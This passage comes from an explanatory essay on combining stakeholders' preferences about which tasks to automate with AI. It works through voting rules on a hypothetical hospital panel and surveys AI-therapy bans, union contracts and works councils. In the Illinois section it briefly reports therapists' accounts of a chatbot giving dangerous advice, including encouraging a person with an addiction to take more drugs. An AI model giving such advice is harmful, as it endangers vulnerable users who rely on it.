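On the hospital's panel, the staff have the most influence only because four of them turned up. Giving each group a fixed share of the vote avoids this, but the winner can then depend on how the shares are set.

| Staff / patients / taxpayers | Mean rating | Approvals | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each (4 / 3 / 2) | Invoices | Therapy | Notes |
| A third for each group | Invoices | Therapy | Three-way tie |
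| 60% / 30% / 10% | Notes | Notes | Notes |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | Therapy | Therapy | Therapy |

When one group has 60% of the vote, all three rules pick its favourite task. Choosing the fairest rule may therefore matter less than deciding each group's share of the vote. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) warns that any choice of weights is subjective and finds little research on how to combine stakeholders' responses.

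In one real case, the stakeholders set the weights themselves. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Participants compared pairs of recipients, and a program used their choices to build a model of each person's priorities. For every new donation, these models ranked the recipients and a weighted Borda count combined the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors gave themselves little weight, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

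The participants mostly liked the result, though three of them struggled to think of an alternative to the Borda count. The program's top twelve suggestions often left out every group's first choice, as one would expect from a rule that favours compromise. The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these clients had no experience of how the charity distributes donations, and the charity had no contact details for them. A hospital would have less justification for letting nurses speak for patients, because it can contact the patients directly.

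Weights based on stake should also differ between tasks. A therapist has a large stake in AI therapy and a small one in invoices. With ratings, the hospital can give her more say on therapy than on invoices. A Borda count makes this awkward because each person's ranking covers all the tasks.

The people who do a task could also have a veto over automating it. If therapists vetoed automating therapy, the hospital would have to choose between notes and invoices, and notes would win 7 to 2. One argument for a veto is that workers know what can go wrong and may lose their livelihoods. But they could also use it to protect their incomes while patients go without treatment, and patients who have waited months for therapy have as much at stake as the therapists.

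A milder right would let each worker decide only whether to use AI in their own work. Sen showed in 1970 that this can also go wrong. Suppose a nurse and a therapist would each like AI to write their own notes, but care more that the other doesn't use it. If each decides alone, both will use AI, although both would prefer that neither did.

### When an objection should block a use

Friis and Riley found that Americans have strong moral objections to AI in a few roles, such as therapist, priest and childminder, and hardly any to AI in clerical work. People who have used AI make similar distinctions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 such Americans and found that they were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than mental or physical health tasks.

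Strong feeling alone doesn't justify blocking a use of AI. Whether AI therapy is wrong, for example, doesn't depend on how many people like it or object to it. A survey can show how many people object, but not whether they are right. It can also help determine whether a use would force something on people that they find unacceptable.

How much weight an objection to automation should get depends on whether the objector can avoid the automated service. If a hospital offers AI therapy to adults who ask for it and keeps its human therapists, objectors can choose a person, and a taxpayer's dislike of the idea should count as one preference among many. But if the hospital closes its human service, patients who object have nowhere else to go, and their objection should block the change even if they are a minority. Childcare is harder still, because the child doesn't choose and may be too young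 to complain. Checking invoices is the easiest case, because few people mind who does it as long as the sums are right.

A hospital that wants to let people block the automation of a task has to ask them directly whether they want to block it, because a rating of 1 can mean indifference as well as opposition. It should ask again every few years in case their views change.

### What a list of preferences leaves out

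A rule for combining preferences can only choose among the uses on the list. In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who wanted at least some automation could describe how AI should do a task. In 66% of the usable answers, they wanted AI to help or work alongside them, and in 48% they wanted it to do the work itself, with many answers including both. A list that just says "medical notes" can't capture these preferences. The most popular choice might be software that drafts the notes while the nurse talks, reads them back to the patient and deletes the recording, but people can't vote for that until someone thinks of it and adds it to the list.

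Automation may also affect people outside the panel. If the invoice software wrongly rejects bills, small suppliers, who had no vote, will be paid late. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, which uses WORKBank to judge tests of AI, acknowledges that workers' preferences leave out consumers, firms, students and the long-run effects of innovation.

People's ratings also may not reflect their needs. Someone with severe depression may need therapy more than anything else on the list but rate it low because they expect nothing to help, or they may be too ill to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Sen's view that rankings may be enough for a vote, but that a planner judging what is best for society may need other information, such as how well off people are and what they are able to do. On this view, the hospital would consider the length of the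 waiting list and how many patients get worse while on it, alongside the panel's ratings.

### Budgets of points and common ground

Giving people a fixed number of points to divide makes them choose between options, whereas with ratings they can give everything a 5. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes an experiment in Zurich in which people voted on imaginary city projects in several formats, including dividing five points among the projects they liked. They preferred ranking projects or dividing points over just ticking the ones they approved of.

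In quadratic voting, each person gets a number of tokens, and casting *n* votes for an option takes *n*² tokens, so one vote takes 1, two take 4 and three take 9. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes the argument that this encourages honesty, because people will spend the extra tokens only on what they care about most. In some versions, voters buy their tokens with money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that giving everyone the same number removes the advantage of wealth.

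Suppose each member of the hospital's panel has 100 tokens and can use them to vote for or against each task, in proportion to how far their rating of that task is from 3.

| | Notes | Therapy | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each staff member | +4.5 | −8.9 | 0 |
| Each patient | 0 | +7.1 | −7.1 |
| Each taxpayer | −6.7 | +3.3 | +6.7 |
| Total for all nine | +4.6 | −7.9 | −7.9 |

Notes rank first, mainly because the staff spend 80 of their 100 tokens opposing therapy. But the patients' original ratings were all within a point of 3, while the staff and taxpayers felt more strongly. Because everyone spends 100 tokens regardless of how much they care, the method shows what matters most to each person but hides this difference between people.

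Quadratic voting is also harder to understand. Wellings et al. (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, tested screen designs that help voters keep track of their tokens, and used ordinary point voting as a simpler substitute for quadratic voting. But in 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting, with 100 tokens each, to decide which spending bills should come first.

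If the hospital can afford several projects, it can choose more than one winner. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, and a project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. With $90,000 and nine people, each person would control $10,000, so the four staff could fund a $40,000 notes project by themselves. That would leave $50,000 for what the others want. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) extends this method by giving part of the virtual money to values that the participants have weighted together. Everyone then gets a receipt showing how their share was spent.

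Other methods look for common ground. In Polis, a software program, people write short statements and vote on each other's. The program groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that every group supports. Taiwan used it in 2015 to consult the public on how to regulate Uber, and in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used it to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow.

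All three groups on the hospital's panel don't approve of any one task, so this approach would return nothing at first. Someone could then propose letting AI draft notes if the patient agrees to the recording and the nurse signs the result, and all three groups might accept that. But statements that everyone supports are often too vague to act on. Polis also groups people by how they vote, not by what they have at stake, so therapists who are outnumbered in their group could still lose.

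### Adding cost, capability and numbers

A popular task may be expensive to automate, too hard for AI, or relevant to only a few people. A common remedy is to multiply these factors together:

score = (mean rating − 1) × capability × people affected / cost

Subtracting 1 gives a task nobody wants automated a score of zero. Here are the panel's ratings combined with **invented** figures for the rest. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

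| | Notes | Therapy | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating − 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.11 |
| Share of cases AI handles well | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| People affected each year | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Cost | 600 | 150 | 30 |
| **Score** | **80** | 13 | 19 |
| Score if each therapy patient counts ten times | 80 | **133** | 19 |
| Score using the square root of people affected | 0.46 | 0.24 | **1.10** |

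Invoices had the highest mean rating, but notes now lead by a wide margin because they affect so many people. The panel's wishes are the same in every row, so the order depends on how those people are counted. It would be reasonable to count each therapy patient ten times, since good therapy can change a patient's life while better notes may save a few minutes, and therapy then comes first. Using the square root of the number of people, which stops large numbers from dominating the score, puts invoices first.

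In the basic formula, those wishes hardly affect the ranking, because ratings differ by a few points while the number of people differs a hundredfold. Notes would stay in first place even if their mean rating fell from 3.0 to 1.5, a level at which most of the panel would want no automation of notes at all. Costs can vary widely too. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimated the cost of improving a small language model on individual test questions. Questions that were cheapest to improve through the model's initial training typically cost 29 times as much as those cheapest to improve by fine-tuning it on examples.

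Its formula for how much a skill should count in a test of AI avoids part of this problem. In its simplest form, the weight is

value to people × *x* / (*x* + *r* × *s*)

where *x* is how easily effort improves the skill, *s* is how noisy the test is, and *r* is how much the developer dislikes risk. The fraction is never above 1, so being easy to improve can't make a skill count for more than people value it. It can still change the order. If *r* × *s* is 1, a skill worth 4 with an *x* of 1 gets a weight of 2, while a skill worth 3 with an *x* of 3 gets 2.25.

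Another option is to add scores rather than multiply them. A San Francisco food task force, FSTF (2023), set out a method for comparing proposals that weights each criterion from 1 to 3 and scores every option from 1 to 10 on each one. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the criterion's weight. The limited scale keeps one large number from dominating, but someone has to decide how many points 30,000 people are worth compared with 300. A high score for low cost can also offset the fact that nobody wants the task automated.

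It would be safer for the hospital to first drop any task that either the people who do it or the people it serves rate below a minimum, then rank the rest by cost, capability and reach. With a minimum of 2, therapy drops out because staff rated it 1, so the hospital has to be willing to defend that cutoff to the patients on the waiting list. It should also recalculate the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights and publish each task's highest and lowest rank.

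## Ways to act on public preferences

A hospital that has ranked its tasks can act on the ranking because it buys the software and employs the staff. Most people who answer surveys about AI can't do either, so their answers change something only if a legislature passes a law, workers reach an agreement with employers, a public body spends money, or an AI company builds something different. Laws and agreements have already made AI harder to use in a few roles where people object to it. There is less evidence that public requests have led to new uses.

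### Laws against AI therapy

Seven US states now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder (2026), *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. Illinois acted early, in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* divides a therapist's work almost task by task.

| AI may | AI may not |
|---|---|
| Schedule appointments and send reminders | Make therapeutic decisions on its own |
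| Process bills and insurance claims | Communicate with clients as part of their therapy |
| Prepare therapy notes, with the client's written consent if it records or transcribes the session | Produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved |
| Analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, subject to the therapist's review | Detect emotions or mental states |

The therapist stays responsible for everything the AI produces, and the state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. This division resembles public opinion. Friis and Riley found strong moral objections to automating the work of marriage and family therapists, but broad support for AI as an assistant in most occupations.

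Public opinion doesn't seem to have prompted the law, though. Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) reports that a group of social workers asked the legislator Bob Morgan to look into therapy bots. Therapists told him about chatbots giving dangerous advice, including one that encouraged a person with an addiction to take more drugs. Existing licensing rules also made it easier to legislate, because states already license therapists and could reserve therapy for licence holders. Legislators can't take the same approach with the clergy, whom states don't license, even though Americans object more to automating that job.

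The law has changed which products companies offer. Newsday (2025) reported that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to email their legislators. Another app, Earkick, stayed and changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". Many state laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody markets them as therapy. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban*, Gerke, a law professor, sees the fact that some apps have left as a sign that the law is working, but doubts that $10,000 is enough to deter companies. These sources don't show whether people in Illinois now confide in AI any less, and some may have moved from mental health apps to general chatbots.

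Five of the seven states acted in 2026. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), Maine, Vermont, Colorado and Rhode Island restrict the therapy itself, while Tennessee only stops companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho enacted a law similar to Tennessee's in the same week, but Idaho isn't among Ruder's seven, so the total depends on what counts as a ban.

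Other states attach conditions. According to Quartz (2026), Utah bars mental health chatbots from sharing users' health details and makes sure users know they are talking to a machine. A supplier that files a thorough safety policy gets protection against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. New York requires companion chatbots to watch for signs of self-harm and respond to them. Conditions like these suit people who want AI support but worry about its safety, while a ban ignores their wish to use it.

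California nearly joined the seven. A bill on AI therapy passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The same day, he signed the No Robo Bosses Act. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and requires a person to corroborate the system's output if they rely on it primarily. The act's effect will depend on whether managers investigate or just sign what the software recommends.

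WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that California's union federation sponsored the act and the business group CalChamber led the opposition. The act was one of several union successes that day. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had told the governor his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. They won seven, and he vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. Unlike people who answer a survey, the unions had political support to offer the governor.

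### What workers have negotiated

Hollywood's writers won their main AI protections in 2023, after a long strike. Their contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, and writers who wanted to use it needed the studio's consent. Studios also had to disclose any use of AI in material they provided to writers (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). The Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2026) says all of these protections remain in the new contract, which runs until May 2030. The new contract also requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train commercial AI. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but this is much weaker than a right to refuse the deal.

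TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains how the actors' new contract treats "synthetic performers", AI-generated actors that aren't copies of a real person. A producer who wants to use one in a role that a union actor could play must notify the union, SAG-AFTRA, and negotiate. The producer has to show that the synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed the actor's pay, so replacing an actor to save money could cost the producer more than hiring one.

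The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks this uncertainty will deter studios, as will a process he expects to take about a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that union leaders expect these provisions to keep AI actors rare. Two studio sources told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them, so it's too early to check. They gave the same reason for rejecting the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, under which studios would have paid the union whatever a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* describes strong support for the contract, but members voted on the whole package, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the AI terms.

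German workers can influence their employer's use of AI without striking, by electing a works council, a committee with legal rights over certain decisions at work. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing AI that can monitor staff. If the employer goes ahead without it, the council can seek an injunction, and the employer may have to suspend the software. The need for agreement doesn't depend on whether workers want the task automated, but it applies to many AI tools because they record what each user does.

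These rights have limits. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) describes a company that encouraged its staff to use ChatGPT voluntarily. A Hamburg court rejected the works council's objection, partly because employees used private accounts and the company hadn't installed ChatGPT on its devices. That leaves a gap in these rights when staff feel they can't refuse to use a tool their employer encourages.

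Works councils may also improve automation. A German study of more than 230 cases, described in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, found that managers involved the council from the outset in about 53% of cases, and that employees in those cases were less likely to report more intense work. This may be because well-run companies are better at both consulting people and avoiding overwork. ZEW's *Technologisation* reports that between 2015 and 2018, robots raised productivity more in plants with a works council. One of the researchers credits councils with getting suitable robots installed and staff properly trained. If this also holds for AI, giving workers a say could help employers choose tools that people want to use, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* calls the subject "largely unstudied".

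### Paying for uses the market neglects

If people want AI for something that few customers can pay for, a veto won't get it built, but a government or charity can fund it with a grant, a prize or a promise to buy the result. Help for people with disabilities is a good candidate. It was the second most popular hope in Anthropic's Public Record, but many disabilities are rare and many disabled people have low incomes.

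Suppose an AI speech aid would cost $24 million to develop and $300 each to make. It would help 20,000 people, who can afford $500 each. A company that sold one to all of them would make $200 per device, or $4 million in total. It would still lose $20 million after development costs, so it won't develop the device. Now suppose a public fund promises another $1,100 for each person who chooses the device.

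| | No public money | All 20,000 choose it | 10,000 choose it | Nobody chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the public | – | $22 million | $11 million | 0 |
| Company's profit | −$20 million if it sold to all | +$2 million | −$11 million | −$24 million |

The public pays only for devices that people choose, even if the survey behind the project overstated demand. The company carries that risk, so it may ask for a higher payment. With a grant, the funder carries the risk because it pays before anyone knows whether the product will work or people will want it. Grants are therefore better for early research that no company would risk its own money on.

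In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion toward buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Some of the vaccines were already close to completion, so the scheme is better evidence that purchase promises can increase supply than that they can start research.

Public bodies can also buy software for their own staff. Emergency dispatchers in WORKBank were among the workers who most wanted their record-keeping automated, and many dispatchers work for local government. A city could ask its own dispatchers whether they agree, and should do so before it commissions any software. The British government had already built Consult, its tool for sorting consultation responses, when Nesta asked the public about it. The answers could still improve the safeguards, but they came too late to inform the decision to build the tool.

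### What companies have done with the answers

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, an early case of an AI company acting on public input. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the rules for Claude 3, a widely used model released in 2024. The exercise did not ask people which tasks AI should take over.

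Anthropic connects its later Public Record survey to policy rather than products. It calls its proposals for independent safety tests, government power to block dangerous AI, and support for workers "relevant to these findings", which doesn't mean the findings led to them. Asked what would best make AI benefit humanity, respondents most often chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%), which Anthropic's short description of its proposals doesn't mention.

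Researchers have used preferences about tasks more directly, to choose the chores in BEHAVIOR-1K and the work tested in JobBench. Such tests could influence deployment, because developers train their models to do well on the tests they care about. Confirming this influence would require a company to say that it trained for JobBench or built a product because of it.

### Why it is easier to stop a use than to start one

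A governor or a works council can block a use of AI with a single decision. Introducing one requires engineers, money, a buyer and staff willing to use it, and the project stops if any of these is missing. Blocking also costs the objectors little, whereas someone has to fund a new product before it earns anything.

The people who want a task automated are rarely organised. Therapists have professional associations and actors have a union, and both groups can lose their livelihoods to automation. A payroll clerk who wants to stop issuing corrections spends perhaps an hour a week on them and has no association lobbying for better software. Patients on a waiting list may have much more at stake, but they don't know each other and hope to leave the list soon.

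Companies regularly automate tasks that people want automated because they notice what sells. A company that builds bookkeeping software because bookkeepers buy it has no reason to cite a survey, so the record of decisions based on surveys leaves out most of these cases. Surveys are most useful where sales reveal little about what people want, such as when the buyer isn't the user or the people who want something can't afford it.

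In the Public Record, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. Independent experts can't pass laws or launch products, so it is hard to tell from public opinion who should act. One way to use the public's trust in experts would be to have them run the surveys and publish the priorities, and to have legislators and companies explain any decision to ignore those priorities.

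### Objections to steering

People's views may change once they have used a technology, so a ban could outlast the fear that prompted it. Newsday describes the first known randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team published in March 2025. After eight weeks, users with anxiety, depression or eating disorders had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who hadn't used it, and they rated it as similar to a therapist. Staff monitored every conversation, so the result doesn't apply to an unsupervised app. But Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, points out that Illinois offers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective.

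Decisions about AI use should expire. The writers and studios have to renegotiate by 2030, but the Illinois act has no end date. A legislature could require a new vote after three years and exempt supervised trials in the meantime. Because states introduced their bans at different times, researchers could compare waiting lists, emergency visits and use of general chatbots in states with and without a ban.

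Asking workers may also protect incumbents at other people's expense. When Illinois passed its law, the state said it would protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" (quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy*, 2025). Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, sums up the message as "humans only need apply". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists associations of psychologists, family therapists and care providers as sponsors of the vetoed bill. Yet nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few providers, according to a press release from the bill's own author (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*).

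This objection is a good reason to ask patients as well as therapists, especially patients who can't get an appointment. But therapists' views still matter because they see the harm when a chatbot gives bad advice. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, argues that people with serious problems deserve more than a bot offered in place of missing staff. Workers also don't always resist automation of their own jobs. In WORKBank, workers' average ratings were above the midpoint of the automation scale for nearly half of their own tasks.

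A more technical objection is that nobody can steer a general-purpose model one task at a time. A chatbot uses the same ability to draft a therapist's notes and to comfort a distressed user, so training it never to discuss feelings would make it worse at both. But companies, employers and governments can still change much about how the model is used.

| What they can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Products | Ash withdrew its therapy app from Illinois |
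| Evaluations | JobBench tests work that people want to delegate |
| Training data | Studios must tell the writers' guild when they license scripts for AI training |
| Price | Replacing an actor may cost a studio more than the actor's pay |
| Permissions | In Illinois, a therapist must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts |

These measures control what companies sell and employers use much better than what people do in private. That limit may be acceptable for therapy, because an adult who chooses to confide in a chatbot doesn't force AI on anyone who objects, though the chatbot's safety still matters.

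Finally, a company may run a survey mainly to look as if it listens. Outsiders can't judge its motives, but they can check whether the answers could change its plans if it publishes beforehand the decision that depends on the result. For example, it might promise not to launch an AI claims assessor unless at least half of patients would accept one with a human check, and let an independent pollster choose the sample and wording. A company that won't commit in advance may still learn something useful, but it shouldn't present the survey as giving the public a say.

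### Judging a claim of public demand

Companies often say that a new AI product is what people want. Six questions help to test the claim.

1. Who answered? Managers can't speak for their staff, and a product's users can't speak for people who avoid it.
2. Did people want AI to do this task, or to help with it? Support for "AI in medicine" could mean either.
3. How many people answered about this particular task? A few dozen answers rarely settle what most people want.
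4. What would they give up for it? A wish means more if it survives a price, a longer wait or a risk to someone's job.
5. Do people keep using the product when they are free to stop? Usage figures say little about demand if an employer made it compulsory.
6. What did the company change or cancel because of the answers? If it can't name anything, it may have decided what to build before it asked.
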